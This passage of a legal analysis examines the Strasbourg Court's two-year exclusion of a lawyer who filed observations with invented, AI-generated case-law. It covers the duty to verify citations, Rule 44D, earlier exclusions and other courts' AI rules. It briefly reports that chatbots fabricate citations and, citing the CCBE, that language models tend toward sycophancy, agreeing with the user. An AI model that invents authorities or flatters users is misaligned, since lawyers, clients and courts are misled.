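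The newest models in these tests date from the first half of 2026, and later ones may well do better. Combining models also helps. Demir halved the wrong citations from the best text-generating model by accepting its answer only when a second model of a different type agreed, and left the rest for a person to review. In the New York test, only 8 of the 3,396 statements were misjudged by all seven models. A lawyer could sensibly use such tools to decide which citations to read first, and treat any disagreement as a warning. Agreement is weaker evidence, because two models can both accept a case that is on the right subject but doesn't support the stated holding.

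## The duty to verify and the guidance given to Strasbourg lawyers

The duty to verify requires a lawyer to check every authority against a reliable source before filing it. Software can shorten this work, but the lawyer who files the document is still responsible for it. The duty differs from a duty to disclose the use of AI, a duty of candour towards the court, and a ban on AI, and a lawyer can meet any one of these obligations and breach another.

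### How the duties come apart

Some courts ask lawyers to disclose their use of AI, which is a separate duty from verifying citations. A US appeals court ordered two lawyers to state in their filings for two years whether they had used generative AI, and to name the program, according to sud.ua's *In the USA, the court harshly punished lawyers for fabricated cases*. Suppose the lawyer for the journalist fined over a leaked document drafts her observations with a chatbot, reads every cited judgment in HUDOC, deletes the citations that fail, and files the rest without mentioning the chatbot. She has verified her citations but would be in breach of an order like the American one. If she instead files the raw draft with a note that AI wrote it and that nobody has checked the case-law, she has disclosed fully but breached the duty to verify, because she has left the checking to the Registry.

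The duty of candour concerns honesty. The CCBE's *Guide on the use of generative AI by lawyers* (2025) recalls the profession's principle that a lawyer must never "knowingly give false or misleading information to the court". A lawyer who files a judgment invented by a chatbot, sincerely believing that it exists, is careless rather than dishonest, but she lies if she then tells the court that she has read it. The Law Society of Ireland's *Canadian lawyer 'misled court on AI use'* (2026) describes a disciplinary case that involved both failures. The lawyer had cited four cases in a document prepared with ChatGPT. Three did not exist and the fourth contradicted her argument. She then misled the court and her regulator about how she had prepared the document, and a Canadian tribunal suspended her for six months. Honest answers would have avoided the finding that she misled them, but not the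 finding about the citations.

A ban on AI applies even when the result is good. According to *A survey of guidance on the use of generative artificial intelligence*, the Chief Justice of New South Wales has prohibited generative AI in the drafting of witness statements and expert reports, though he allows it for chronologies and summaries. A lawyer there who uses a chatbot to draft a witness statement breaks the rule even if the witness confirms every word. The duty to verify applies whether or not a lawyer uses AI, so a lawyer can breach it by copying a citation from a colleague's old pleading without opening the judgment.

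The duty to verify has a practical advantage over disclosure rules and bans, because a lawyer knows whether she has read a judgment even when she does not know whether AI contributed to her draft. Software makers now add AI features to everyday programs through routine updates, and the CCBE warns that users may not notice.

### Where the Strasbourg duty comes from

Lawyers' duty to check their citations comes mainly from decisions about careless applications, the most detailed of which is the European Court of Human Rights' *Stevančević v. Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2017). No provision of the Rules of Court states the duty explicitly.

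Mr Stevančević, a former Yugoslav army officer, complained in 2009 that he could not recover his flat in Sarajevo. He did not mention that the authorities had paid him about €21,500 in compensation two years earlier. When the Government pointed this out, he replied that he had not known about the payment, which the Chamber found highly improbable. It also observed that neither he nor his lawyer seemed to have checked the bank account whose details he had given the authorities, and it rejected the application as an abuse of the right to apply.

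The Chamber then said that it expected lawyers in general to show "professional prudence", cooperate meaningfully with the Court and "inquire diligently into all the details of the case". Wilful or negligent misuse of the Court's resources could damage their credibility, and if the misuse was systematic, the Court might ban individual lawyers from representing applicants. Because negligence is included, a lawyer can breach the duty without intending to deceive anyone.

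A Committee of the European Court of Human Rights repeated the warning almost word for word in *Krišto and Others v. Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2021). Ninety applicants had complained that the authorities were not enforcing national judgments in their favour. But the authorities had enforced most of the judgments before the Government received notice of the case, and the applicants had not told the Court. The Committee rejected the whole application, although its table still listed many of the judgments as unenforced. Clients can evidently lose their whole case because of what their lawyer fails to check or report.

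Both decisions concern missing facts, whereas the Romanian lawyer gave a false account of the law, but the same reasoning readily applies. If a lawyer must find out whether money has reached her client's bank account, she can hardly be free to cite a judgment she has never opened, especially when the judgment is much easier to find. The European Court of Human Rights did not name the case-law behind its November 2026 decision, but the phrase about professional prudence and the Chamber's complaint about work "incompatible with the Court's real functions" both match *Stevančević*.

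Two published Rules of the European Court of Human Rights support the duty to verify. Rule 44A requires the parties, governments as well as applicants, to cooperate fully in the proceedings and to take any action within their power that the Court considers necessary for the proper administration of justice. It is too general to guide anyone on how to treat a citation. Rule 36 § 4 (b) is more relevant because it allows the President of the Chamber to refuse all or part of a representative's "misleading" submissions, and its wording does not require proof that the representative meant to mislead.

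The practice direction on written pleadings, which the President last amended in 2014, does not require lawyers to confirm that the judgments they cite exist. It calls for legal arguments on admissibility and the merits, headings in the style of the Court's own judgments, and a reference for every annexed document. Observations full of invented case-law could meet all its formal requirements.

National law is another source of the duty to verify. The Chamber could point to Romania's Law no. 51/1995, so a Romanian advocate can hardly say that the Court had imposed a new obligation on her without warning. But national law can't be the whole basis, because advocates from 46 States may appear before the Court, each under their own professional rules, and the President of the Chamber may approve a representative who belongs to no bar. Only the Court's own case-law sets the same standard for all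 of them.

### What the Court has told representatives about AI

As of early December 2026, the Court appears to have issued no practice direction or notice to representatives on the use of AI. Its *Practice directions* page lists eleven subjects, from interim measures to the recusal of judges, and AI is not among them. The revision it announced on 1 July 2026 concerns former Registry members, not AI. The November press release traces the duty to verify to national law, professional rules and case-law. If a direction on AI had existed, the Court would probably have cited it there.

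The release is therefore the closest thing to official guidance, though it lacks the standing of a practice direction. Lawyers can't tell from it how closely they must read a long judgment, or whether they may rely on a co-representative's checks.

The Court could easily reach many of the lawyers who file observations by posting a one-page notice on eComms, its platform for exchanging documents with applicants' lawyers. More than 18,000 representatives have used eComms, according to Registry figures in the Council of Europe compilation.

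### What the professions advise

The Council of Bars and Law Societies of Europe (CCBE) treats verifying AI output as part of professional competence, which in its view includes understanding the technical products a lawyer uses. It warns that lawyers who use unverified output risk misconduct proceedings, contempt of court and claims from clients.

Its advice is that lawyers should verify AI output "where the use case requires". A footnote says they might not need to when the task carries no risk, or when the recipient knows that the output is unverified and understands the dangers. The second exception makes sense for a client who wants a quick, rough overview of the case-law. It can't sensibly extend to observations filed in Strasbourg, because the Chamber expected the lawyer to finish her checks before submitting anything to the Court.

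The CCBE also describes sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with the user. This is a particular danger with misused citations, because a lawyer who asks a chatbot whether a judgment supports her argument has already revealed the answer she wants. In its *Technical guide on the use of AI tools and models by lawyers* (2026), the CCBE asks lawyers to know enough about the technology to recognise when not to use a particular tool and when to consult a specialist. For Strasbourg work, this should at least include knowing whether a program searches a case-law database or generates citations without looking them up.

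Laurent Pettiti, the Paris lawyer who addressed a Council of Europe drafting group in May 2026, was blunter about responsibility. He wrote in the Council of Europe compilation that lawyers must keep complete command of the legal reasoning and systematically check what AI produces, and that the lawyer remains "seul responsable" (solely responsible) for the content, style, coherence and rigour of submissions to the Court. On this view, a lawyer can't blame the company that sold her the software. The formula is less useful when two lawyers represent the same applicant, as in the Romanian case, because it does not settle which of them is responsible.

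Pettiti also expects lawyers to explain possible uses of AI to their clients and to obtain informed consent where necessary. The CCBE asks for somewhat less, calling for transparency when a lawyer can reasonably assume that an informed client would object, set conditions or have other reservations. Neither proposes that lawyers declare their use of AI in their observations.

The Bucharest bar carries the French version of the CCBE guide on its website, so at least one Romanian bar had made the advice available to its members. In its October 2026 statement about AI answers, the national bar argued for using lawyers, which is no substitute for instructions on how to check citations. The CCBE's guides are advisory, and a lawyer who ignores them faces a sanction only if a court or her own bar imposes one.

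All this advice depends on a person checking critically, which is harder than it sounds. According to the Council of Europe compilation, Veronika Fikfak told the same drafting group that people who work with algorithms tend either to follow a recommendation blindly or to dismiss it automatically. She was talking about judges and Registry lawyers, but an advocate facing a deadline is surely no less prone to this. The Chamber's requirement that lawyers check "independently" is a good one for this reason. A lawyer who reads the judgment before the chatbot's account of it is more likely to notice if they differ.

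### Whether lawyers had fair warning

A lawyer facing exclusion might object that the Court never told her the rules. The argument runs as follows:

1. A court should not punish a professional unless she could have foreseen that her conduct was forbidden and what might follow from it.
2. The Strasbourg Court had published no rule on the use of AI.
3. Without such a rule, she could not have foreseen that filing unchecked AI output might lead to her exclusion.
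4. Her exclusion was therefore unfair.

The Strasbourg Court would find the first premise awkward to reject. Under Article 10 of the Convention, a State may restrict freedom of expression only by measures "prescribed by law", and the Court has long taken this to mean law whose consequences people can reasonably foresee. That standard applies to States and does not automatically apply when the Court disciplines its own advocates, but the Court would look foolish if it demanded less of itself. The second premise also appears to be true.

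The third is the weak one, because the duty to verify does not depend on the tool. If a trainee invented a judgment and a lawyer filed it unread, nobody would accept the lack of a practice direction on trainees as an excuse for the lawyer. The Court had told lawyers in *Stevančević* in 2017 that negligent misuse of its resources could end in a ban, and it repeated this in *Krišto* in 2021.

National courts have reasoned similarly. The UK's Upper Tribunal tells lawyers to check citations and quotations against reputable legal sources, according to EIN, an immigration law information service. The Czech Constitutional Court received a complaint citing 12 decisions attributed to it and to the Strasbourg court, and found that a substantial portion did not exist. According to IRPA, an Italian research institute, the Czech court relied on a general power to fine a party who grossly obstructs proceedings.

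So a lawyer could foresee that she must not file invented case-law. It is less clear that she could foresee a two-year exclusion, and on this point the objection still has some force. The 2017 warning was about misuse that occurs "systematically", which a lawyer could fairly take to mean misconduct in case after case. The November release describes errors in a single set of observations. Those errors were numerous and repeated, so they may count as systematic, though that is not the most natural reading of the word. The two earlier decisions also cited Rule 36 § 4 (b) as the basis for a ban, whereas the President used Rule 44D. No published scale of penalties mentioned two years.

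However, Rule 44D is public. It does not require systematic misconduct, and it allows exclusion for a definite or an indefinite period. Anyone who read it knew that exclusion was possible in exceptional circumstances, but not how bad a document had to be to qualify. The objection does not undermine the finding of a breach, but it has some weight against the severity of the penalty. It will be weaker for the next lawyer, who will have been warned by the November announcement.

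A practice direction could remove most of the remaining doubt by explaining what counts as an adequate check and who must carry it out when two lawyers share a case, though the Court doesn't need one to create the duty. It would be better to write the direction about citations than about AI, because a text tied to today's chatbots would soon be out of date and lawyers might infer from it that false citations from other sources matter less.

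### Applicants without lawyers, and lawyers without money

The Chamber held the Romanian lawyer to the standard of a reasonably competent professional. This standard does not fit a prisoner who writes his own application. An invented judgment in his application will waste a little of the Registry's time, but the Court knows its own case-law and can decide the complaint without relying on his citations.

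If the President of the Chamber lets an applicant present her own case after the Government has been notified of it, she is in a more difficult position because she must now make legal arguments. As a party, she must cooperate with the Court under Rule 44A. Rule 44D, however, covers an advocate or another person appointed as representative, so on its wording the President could not use it to exclude an applicant from her own case. The Court could reject her application as abusive, but the decisions discussed above concern untrue or withheld facts, and the judges can correct a false statement of law themselves. It would make more sense to disregard the citation and tell her why. If she then kept filing invented judgments, the Court could more fairly treat this as abuse, since *Stevančević* also refers to manifestly abusive conduct that creates needless work.

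These applicants, and lawyers who act for little or no money, may have the most to gain from AI. The CCBE lists better access to lawyers for underserved people among AI's potential benefits. In Strasbourg, for example, a language model can translate a Romanian draft into usable French in minutes, at almost no cost.

The duty to verify reduces this saving. At the 14 minutes per citation assumed earlier, a lawyer needs more than nine hours to check 40 citations. The European Court of Human Rights may order the State to reimburse legal costs, but only those that the applicant has actually and necessarily incurred, that are reasonable in amount, and that relate to a violation it has found. Its practice direction on compensation claims excludes applicants' own hours, so an applicant who checks her own citations gets nothing for the work, even if she wins.

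Better tools also cost money. Hogan Lovells, an international law firm, said the English Bar Council's guidance of November 2025 nudges lawyers towards private systems by warning strongly about public chatbots, verification and confidentiality. Large commercial firms can fund such systems more easily than publicly funded practitioners, the firm added. Pettiti worries similarly about small firms and suggests that bars share some of the costs.

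The argument is sound for drafting tools. A lawyer acting for an asylum seeker should not paste her client's history into a free chatbot, and she may not be able to afford a secure alternative. Checking a Strasbourg citation raises neither problem, because the judgments are public and HUDOC is free. The Registry also runs a case-law analysis platform, ECHR-KS, which it updates weekly and publishes in English, French, Romanian, Turkish and Ukrainian. The platform does not bind the Court and can't replace the judgment, but it can help a lawyer find the right one. She can also cite fewer judgments, since ten that she has read will probably serve her client better than forty that she has not. Checking ten citations takes 2 hours 20 minutes on the same assumptions.

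Unverified observations do not give a poor client much access to justice either. Mr Stevančević and the applicants in *Krišto* lost their entire applications over information that they or their lawyers should have given the Court. A client whose observations rest on invented case-law may keep her application, but she loses most of the benefit of having a lawyer.

Lack of money therefore explains why some lawyers rely heavily on AI. It is a good reason to help them, but it does not excuse them from reading what they cite. Pettiti proposes training, good-practice guides and security checklists, and bars could add a shared citation-checking service. According to the Council of Europe compilation, the Registry is planning an electronic application form that would use AI to guide applicants in their own language. The form should help people who apply without a lawyer meet the formal requirements,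 but the Registry has not proposed that it check any case-law they cite.

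## The power to exclude a representative

Rule 44D lets the President of the European Court of Human Rights exclude a lawyer from every case before the Court at once. This is the harshest measure the Court has against a lawyer, as it cannot take away her licence. Her client can fare worse and lose the whole application under a different provision.

### What Rule 44D requires

The President of the Court decides whether to exclude a representative, on a reasoned proposal by a Chamber. A single judge or a three-judge Committee that finds invented case-law would therefore have to involve a Chamber. The President "may" exclude the representative, which leaves him free to reject the proposal. It is unclear whether he could impose a longer exclusion than the Chamber proposed.

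Before he decides, he must give the lawyer, "any Government concerned" and "any Bar Association concerned" a chance to submit comments. The Rules of the European Court of Human Rights do not define "concerned". If a Romanian lawyer acted against Portugal, both governments might qualify, Portugal as the respondent and Romania because her bar is there. The rule does not guarantee an oral hearing or require anyone to consult the lawyer's clients, although some of them may lose their representative in the middle of a case.

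The President may act only in "exceptional circumstances" and only if he considers that the lawyer's conduct warrants exclusion. "Conduct" includes what a lawyer files, as well as acts such as forging a signature or lying to the Registry. The Rules do not define exceptional circumstances. The most useful guidance comes from the European Court of Human Rights' March 2026 decision in *Dmytro Mykolayovych Volozhanin against Ukraine and Ruslan Mykhaylovych Znakovan against Ukraine*, which concerned two men who gave false dates for their detention. The Chamber rejected their applications and added, citing its 2023 decision in *Ferrara and Others v. Italy*, that it could seek to exclude a lawyer if the conduct was "systematic or otherwise aggravated".

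The words "or otherwise aggravated" weaken the objection that the Romanian lawyer had no fair warning. The warning in *Stevančević* covered only systematic misuse, but under the wider test a single document can be enough if it is sufficiently bad. Lawyers still have to guess what makes carelessness aggravated. After November 2026, the obvious candidates are the number of errors, how easy they were to find, and a grudging admission, but the Registry's release does not mention this test.

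An exclusion may be "for a definite or indefinite period", with no minimum, maximum or scale. The President must give reasons and inform the lawyer, the governments and the bars, but does not have to publish anything.

An excluded lawyer can ask the President to restore her rights. She must give reasons, and the President consults the governments and bars concerned and, where appropriate, the Chamber. There is no waiting period, so a lawyer excluded for two years could apply after six months, perhaps with evidence that a colleague now checks her citations. A lawyer excluded indefinitely has no other way to regain her rights. The request is a poor substitute for an appeal because it goes to the same office that made the order, and the rule does not provide for review by other judges.

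### How the rule changed in 2022

Rule 44D used to be much narrower. The judges of the European Court of Human Rights added it to the Court's Rules on 13 December 2004 under the heading "Inappropriate submissions by a party", and the August 2021 edition still had that text. If a representative made "abusive, frivolous, vexatious, misleading or prolix submissions", the President of the Chamber could exclude them from the proceedings, refuse all or part of the submissions, or make another suitable order. The old Rule 36 § 4 (b) also let the President of the Chamber remove an applicant's representative in exceptional circumstances, whatever the conduct. Neither text mentioned other cases or gave the lawyer a right to comment.

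On 7 February 2022 the judges rearranged these powers:

- The text on abusive and misleading submissions moved to Rule 36 § 4 (b), without the words that allowed exclusion from the proceedings.
- The power to remove an applicant's representative became Rule 36 § 4 (c). The judges limited it expressly to the case in hand and required the President of the Chamber to let the representative comment first.
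- Rule 44D became a power to exclude a representative from all cases, and it passed from the President of the Chamber to the President of the Court.

The wording of each Rule is the same in the January 2024 and September 2025 editions of the Rules of Court. The renumbering of Rule 36 § 4 can mislead readers of older decisions. When the European Court of Human Rights cited Rule 36 § 4 (b) in *Stevančević* in 2017 and *Krišto* in 2021, it meant the power to remove a representative, which is now in § 4 (c).

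### Earlier exclusions

The European Court of Human Rights banned lawyers from all its cases well before a rule clearly allowed it. On 3 March 2010 the President of the Second Section banned Mihailo Petrović, a Serbian lawyer, from representing applicants then or in the future, according to its *Mihailo Petrović against Serbia* (2011). He appeared to be acting in about 400 of the more than 3,500 cases against Serbia. At least three of his applications were on behalf of dead people, and at least one of those had a power of attorney signed after the man's death.

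Petrović kept working on cases despite the ban, sometimes openly as the representative and sometimes only by writing the submissions, and he asked for his fees each time. The Registry reminded him of the ban and later wrote to the Belgrade bar. The bar's president passed the letter to its disciplinary bodies, but the Court heard nothing more from the bar. Petrović then filed hundreds of applications in his own name about other people's disputes, adding a complaint that preparing them had cost him earnings. In October 2011 a Chamber rejected eleven of these applications as an abuse of the right to apply, because he was mainly trying to get round the ban.

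In December 2018 the Court permanently barred a Ukrainian lawyer, Nataliya Tselovalnichenko, from pending and future applications. In its press release, which a case-law website reproduced as *Unprecedented lifelong exclusion of a Ukrainian lawyer*, the Court accused her of filing documents with obvious signs of forgery and of applying on behalf of dead people without disclosing their deaths. It asked clients whose cases had already been notified to the Government to appoint someone else, and let the others wait. It named her and asked the media to spread the news because letters could not reach some of her clients. Nearly 200 people with pending applications lost their lawyer, according to *European Court of Human Rights*, a hostile account on the partisan website truth.in.ua. The head of the Bar Council of Ukraine complained that the Court had presumed the lawyer guilty.

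The 2018 ban had a weak legal basis. Obreja (2019), in *ECtHR Orders Permanent Ban*, pointed out that the rule the Court cited let the President of a Chamber stop a lawyer from assisting "the applicant", which suggests one case. No rule mentioned a permanent ban. She concluded that the Court had probably exceeded its powers, and she saw no sign that it had heard the lawyer first. Her reading of the old text is convincing, but she was wrong to call the ban unprecedented, since Petrović's ban came more than eight years earlier.

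The 2022 text meets most of these objections. The power to exclude a lawyer from all cases is now explicit, the lawyer can comment, and the President must give reasons, but there is still no appeal. Obreja cites a Council of Europe recommendation from 2000 that lawyers facing discipline should be able to take part in the proceedings and to seek judicial review. The recommendation is addressed to States, so it does not bind the Court, but Rule 44D would satisfy only the first part of it.

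The November 2026 order was therefore not the first to exclude a lawyer from all the Court's cases. It may have been the first under the 2022 text, but the Registry did not describe it that way, and the Court need not publish these orders, so there could be earlier ones.

Both earlier bans followed apparent fraud in several applications, and neither had an end date. The Court barred the Romanian lawyer for two years over errors in one set of observations, with no reported finding of dishonesty. Her penalty was lighter, but the Court has now used exclusion against much less serious misconduct.

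### Measures within a single case

Most false citations will not justify barring a lawyer from every case. The judges can respond in other ways, which differ a good deal in whom they hurt.

| Measure | Who decides | What it affects | Who loses most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of submissions, Rule 36 § 4 (b) | President of the Chamber | All or part of a filing | The client, if good arguments go too |
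| Removal, Rule 36 § 4 (c) | President of the Chamber | One representative in one case | The lawyer, and the client who must replace her |
| Exclusion, Rule 44D | President of the Court | One representative in all cases | The lawyer, and any clients with pending cases |
| Rejection for abuse, Article 35 § 3 (a) | The judges examining the application | The whole application | The client |

Refusing a submission can be very mild. If the journalist's lawyer cites three invented judgments in thirty pages, the President of the Chamber can refuse the paragraphs that rely on them and keep the rest. The journalist then loses only arguments that had no support. But if the President refuses the whole document, the journalist may have no answer to the Government's case. The President can also make "any other order" he considers appropriate, which could include telling the lawyer to file a corrected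 version with a copy of every paragraph cited.

Removing a lawyer from one case requires exceptional circumstances. Removal protects the client from a lawyer who keeps making mistakes, but the client then has to find a new lawyer, who must learn the file.

The worst outcome for the client is that the Court rejects the application as an abuse of the right to apply. In *Volozhanin*, the Chamber asked whether the facts were untrue and went to the "very core" of the case, whether anyone had explained the error, and whether it was intentional. A fact belongs to the core if it could decisively influence the Court's judgment on admissibility, the merits or compensation. One applicant said he had spent eleven months in a Kyiv detention centre, but he had spent about three. The other complained that he was still in a prison he had left almost a month earlier. Neither explained the false dates, and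 the Chamber treated their silence as strong evidence of intent. It also expected more of them because they had professional lawyers.

A fabricated citation to the Court's own case-law should seldom meet this test. The Chamber noted that in an earlier Turkish case the Court had not treated the misquotation of a Constitutional Court decision as part of the core. The argument is stronger for Strasbourg judgments, which the judges can easily look up. An invented national judgment is more dangerous because it could lead the judges to admit a case that they should reject. This could happen if the journalist had skipped a national appeal and her lawyer cited a non-existent ruling to show that the appeal would have been useless. Even then, a lawyer who trusted a chatbot did not intend to mislead anyone, though she would need to explain herself promptly.

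The European Court of Human Rights normally treats a representative's actions as the client's own. The two men lost their cases, and the Chamber left it to them to sue their lawyers at home if they had received bad service. The Chamber did not exclude either lawyer, though one had represented hundreds of applicants before the Court and the other dozens. In the Romanian case, the President excluded the lawyer, and there is no reported penalty for her clients. Excluding the lawyer is a fairer way to deal with false citations, since most clients cannot check them.

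### Whether exclusion is proportionate

A sanction is proportionate if it does no more harm than its purpose justifies. That depends partly on whether a milder measure would have worked.

The best argument for excluding the Romanian lawyer is that measures limited to one case would have left her free to file the same kind of document in the next. The Chamber found that she did not check some of her citations at all, which suggests a habit more than a lapse. Future clients had no good way to find this out. The exclusion also has an end date, she can ask the President to shorten it, and it does not prevent her from working in Romania.

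The Court is also short of time. In *Volozhanin*, the Chamber explained that the Court had found violations in more than 800 applications about poor detention conditions in Ukraine since a leading judgment of January 2020, and that over 300 more applications had arrived since the start of 2025. The Court does not always ask the Government for observations in such cases, so it depends on applicants' lawyers to get the facts right. Judges can check case-law without the Government's help, but that also takes time, and when a lawyer files forty unchecked citations, they have to do the checking she should have done.

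The opposing consideration is the lawyer's livelihood. The same exclusion costs some lawyers much more than others. Suppose two advocates each earn €40,000 a year, one with 5% of her income from Strasbourg cases and the other with 80%. Two years of exclusion would cost the first €4,000 and the second €64,000, not counting any damage to their reputations. Rule 44D allows the President to take this into account when he sets the length of an exclusion, but it is unclear from the Registry's release whether he did.

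Clients have an interest in keeping the lawyer they chose. In *T.F. v. Switzerland* (2026), a legal submission, the European refugee network ECRE warns that disciplinary measures and other sanctions may obstruct access to legal representation. The warning concerns sanctions by States, but a client who loses her lawyer is in much the same position whoever removes him. The CCBE (2026) raised a related concern about a proposal to appoint independent representatives for children and other vulnerable applicants. It wanted the Court to give reasons for using that power and to let the person concerned contest the choice of representative. Under Rule 44D, clients have no right even to comment on losing their lawyer. The Court could still ask for their views, and should do so when a case is close to judgment or few lawyers would take it on. But their wishes shouldn't decide the matter, because a client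 may be loyal to a lawyer without knowing that the lawyer has cited invented cases.

The threat of exclusion could also frighten honest users of AI. An advocate in a small office might use a language model to translate her draft into French, check every citation and still miss a false one. If she thinks one mistake could get her excluded for two years, she may give up a useful tool, or use it and deny doing so. The Chamber reduced this risk somewhat by distinguishing a pattern of substantive errors from isolated mistakes. It would help more if the Court made clear that a prompt and full admission counts in the lawyer's favour. Otherwise, a lawyer who discovers an invented case in her observations might be safest keeping quiet.

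The President of the Chamber could also have responded more mildly, by refusing the false passages, warning the lawyer and ordering her to attach the text of every judgment she cited. Nothing public suggests that anyone tried this before the Chamber proposed exclusion. But such an order would have applied only to that case, and Rule 44D does not mention a warning, a fine or a conditional exclusion. The President's only clear way to lighten the penalty is to shorten it.

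On the published facts, some period of exclusion seems justified. The lawyer's numerous substantive errors, including invented cases and citations she had not checked at all, are good evidence that she was not then safe to represent anyone in Strasbourg. Two years is harder to defend for what may have been a first offence in a single case. Six months might have been enough to change her habits and warn other lawyers. Two years looks reasonable if there were fifty false citations or if she gave the Chamber misleading answers, but severe if there were eight and she cooperated.

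### Four test cases

Suppose the journalist's lawyer files observations with one invented judgment, notices it the next morning and writes to the Registry to withdraw it. Her error is neither systematic nor aggravated. The President should not exclude her, and even refusing the passage would achieve little once she had withdrawn it. If the time limit for observations has passed, she needs the President of the Chamber's permission to add a corrected version to the file. Refusing permission would be unwise, because other lawyers would learn that admitting an error brings no benefit.

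It is harder to decide whether to exclude a co-representative who did not draft the observations. Rule 44D depends on the conduct of the particular advocate, so a shared client is not enough. If the colleague never saw the document, he has done nothing that could justify exclusion. If he signed it unread, he also failed to check it, although relying on a trusted colleague once is hardly exceptional. The case for exclusion is stronger if he learns that the drafter's citations are unreliable and signs her next draft without opening any of the judgments. It is stronger still if she is already excluded and he lets her use his name so that she can go on drafting, because he would then be helping her do what Petrović did.

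The European Court of Human Rights can probably exclude an advocate who assists a Government. Rule 44D covers an advocate who represents or assists "a party", which Rule 1 defines to include States, whereas Rule 36 § 4 (c) allows removal only of someone who represents or assists "the applicant". This difference suggests that the judges chose the broader word deliberately. "The advocate" in Rule 44D could mean the applicant's advocate from Rule 36, and the bans of 2010, 2018 and 2026 all concerned applicants' lawyers. But it would be odd to read "a party" more narrowly than Rule 1 defines it. Rule 44D does not appear to cover an adviser who is not an advocate.

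The last case is a State Agent who is a civil servant, not an advocate, and who files observations citing a dozen invented judgments. On its wording, Rule 44D does not cover her, because she is neither "the advocate" nor a person appointed under Rule 36 § 4 (a), which concerns applicants' representatives. The President of the Chamber could still refuse her submissions as misleading, because Rule 36 § 4 (b) applies to the representative of "a party". The President could also order the Government to file a corrected version and, if it failed to comply, take further steps under Rule 44B.

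Before 2022 he could apparently have gone further, because the old Rule 44D let him exclude the representative of "a party" from the proceedings. The judges dropped those words when they moved the text. He might try to use "any other order" for the same purpose, but that would be a strained reading now that removal has its own paragraph, with its own safeguards, for applicants' representatives only. An applicant's lawyer can therefore lose her right to appear for two years over false citations, while an Agent who files the same ones can go on representing the State. Treating Agents differently makes some practical sense, since a State has to act through somebody and normally chooses its own officials. The gap is still uncomfortable, because both sides owe the Court the same duty to cooperate and the Government usually has more people to check citations.

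## What other permanent international courts have done

The Strasbourg Court excluded the Romanian lawyer under a rule that predates ChatGPT. Among the other permanent international courts, only the Caribbean Court of Justice appears to have a rule on how parties may use AI. The rest would have to use their general powers over documents and lawyers, as the Strasbourg Court did.

### The Caribbean Court of Justice

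The Caribbean Court of Justice, based in Trinidad, is the final court of appeal for several countries, including Barbados, Belize and Guyana. It also decides disputes about the treaty behind the Caribbean Community's single market. Its President issued a practice direction, *The Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools in Court Proceedings* (2025), on 14 February 2025. The direction applies to both kinds of case and to everyone who files documents, with or without a lawyer.

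The direction allows lawyers to use generative AI to draft submissions, summarise arguments and do basic research, but not to write or rephrase a witness's evidence, which must reflect only what that person knows. Anyone who wants to use AI to help with an exhibit to a witness statement needs the Court's permission, which is available only in exceptional circumstances. In the request, they must name the program and its version and explain its privacy features and expected advantages.

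The Caribbean Court of Justice explicitly requires lawyers to check every AI-generated citation independently in a reliable source, and it holds people without lawyers responsible for the accuracy of what they file. Nobody has to announce that they used AI or certify that they checked the result, but the court may ask users to disclose it, identify the passages that AI influenced and show how they verified them.

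That last power is the best idea in the document. The Strasbourg Chamber had to infer from the errors that the lawyer had not checked the citations, whereas Caribbean judges could ask a lawyer to show how she had checked hers. A sensible lawyer will therefore note where she found each judgment and which paragraphs she read, which takes a few seconds if she does it at the time.

The penalties are fairly mild. The Court can order costs, reject a document or give it less weight. The direction does not mention excluding a lawyer or reporting her to her bar, though it does not remove any power the Court has under other rules. Costs fall on "the offending party", which, read literally, could make a client pay for her lawyer's failure to check a database.

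One badly worded confidentiality rule forbids users to enter confidential information into "open source" AI tools. The drafters probably meant public chatbots, many of which are not open source. An open-source model can run on a lawyer's own computer without sending data to anyone else.

The Caribbean direction does not mention any incident that prompted it. By contrast, the international commercial court in Qatar issued its AI direction after a lawyer there cited fake cases, according to Mondaq's *The QICDRC Practice Direction on the Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The Caribbean text has already influenced at least one national system. The Belizean courts' practice direction of August 2025, *Ethical Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Court Proceedings*, repeats the Caribbean definition of generative AI almost word for word.

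### The United Nations tribunals

United Nations staff generally cannot sue their employer in national courts, because the UN has immunity. They take employment disputes to the UN Dispute Tribunal instead, and either side can appeal to the UN Appeals Tribunal. Some staff argue their own cases.

The closest known parallel to the Strasbourg case comes from the United Nations Dispute Tribunal in Nairobi. On 8 October 2025 Judge Sean Wallace met the parties to a dispute about a sanction against a former human resources officer. In his order in *Pajtic v. Secretary-General of the United Nations* (2025), he called the parties' submissions "sloppy" and reported that he had given them several examples of plainly wrong citations to case-law and staff rules. He was willing to overlook an occasional typing error, but nearly all the citations were incorrect. He said the tribunal would disregard any incorrect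 citation and was not responsible for searching the case-law for what a party had meant to cite. The applicant's counsel undertook to correct his errors in closing submissions, due nine days later.

The order does not mention AI or make clear whether the authorities existed. "Incorrectly cited" would naturally describe a real judgment with the wrong number, so these may have been ordinary mistakes, though there were unusually many of them. Disregarding a wrong citation takes little effort and does not require the judge to determine what caused the error or whether anyone was dishonest. It can hurt the client if a wrong number hides a good authority, so the chance to correct the errors first was important. Someone also still has to discover that a citation is wrong.

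Seven weeks earlier the same judge had asserted a much stronger power. *Kebede v. Secretary-General of the United Nations* (2025) concerned a supply assistant at the UN Economic Commission for Africa who represented himself and complained that he had been denied a promotion because of bias. The UN's lawyer told the tribunal that no member of the interview panel had any earlier dealings or conflict with the applicant. The judge ordered the UN to produce the interview report, and it did so with the panel members' names blacked out. After a second order, the tribunal learned that two of the four had a history of conflict with the applicant. The judge wrote that the case would have ended differently if the tribunal had believed the lawyer.

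Judge Wallace found a breach of the code of conduct that the UN General Assembly adopted in 2016, which requires representatives to act honestly and candidly. He referred the lawyer to the Secretary-General and to his national bar, and gave the lawyer until 1 September 2025 to explain why the tribunal should not bar him from future cases. The judge based the power to bar him on a court's inherent authority to protect itself and regulate its proceedings, and on a provision of the code that lets the tribunals issue orders to implement it. The judgment left open whether the tribunal would bar him.

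This reasoning would easily cover a lawyer who invents a judgment or lies about having read one. It less clearly covers a lawyer who sincerely trusts a chatbot, because the judge linked the power to violations of "honesty and candour". A later judge could decide that a lawyer is not being candid when she cites judgments she has never opened, but that would extend *Kebede*. The Strasbourg Court's *Stevančević* decision is broader on this point because it expressly includes negligence.

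The UN Dispute Tribunal also went further than the Strasbourg court may be able to, because the lawyer in *Kebede* was a salaried official defending his own organisation. Rule 44D probably does not cover his nearest counterpart in Strasbourg, a civil servant acting as a State's Agent. The judge accepted that the tribunal cannot bar people who represent themselves, because they need access to it to protect their own rights.

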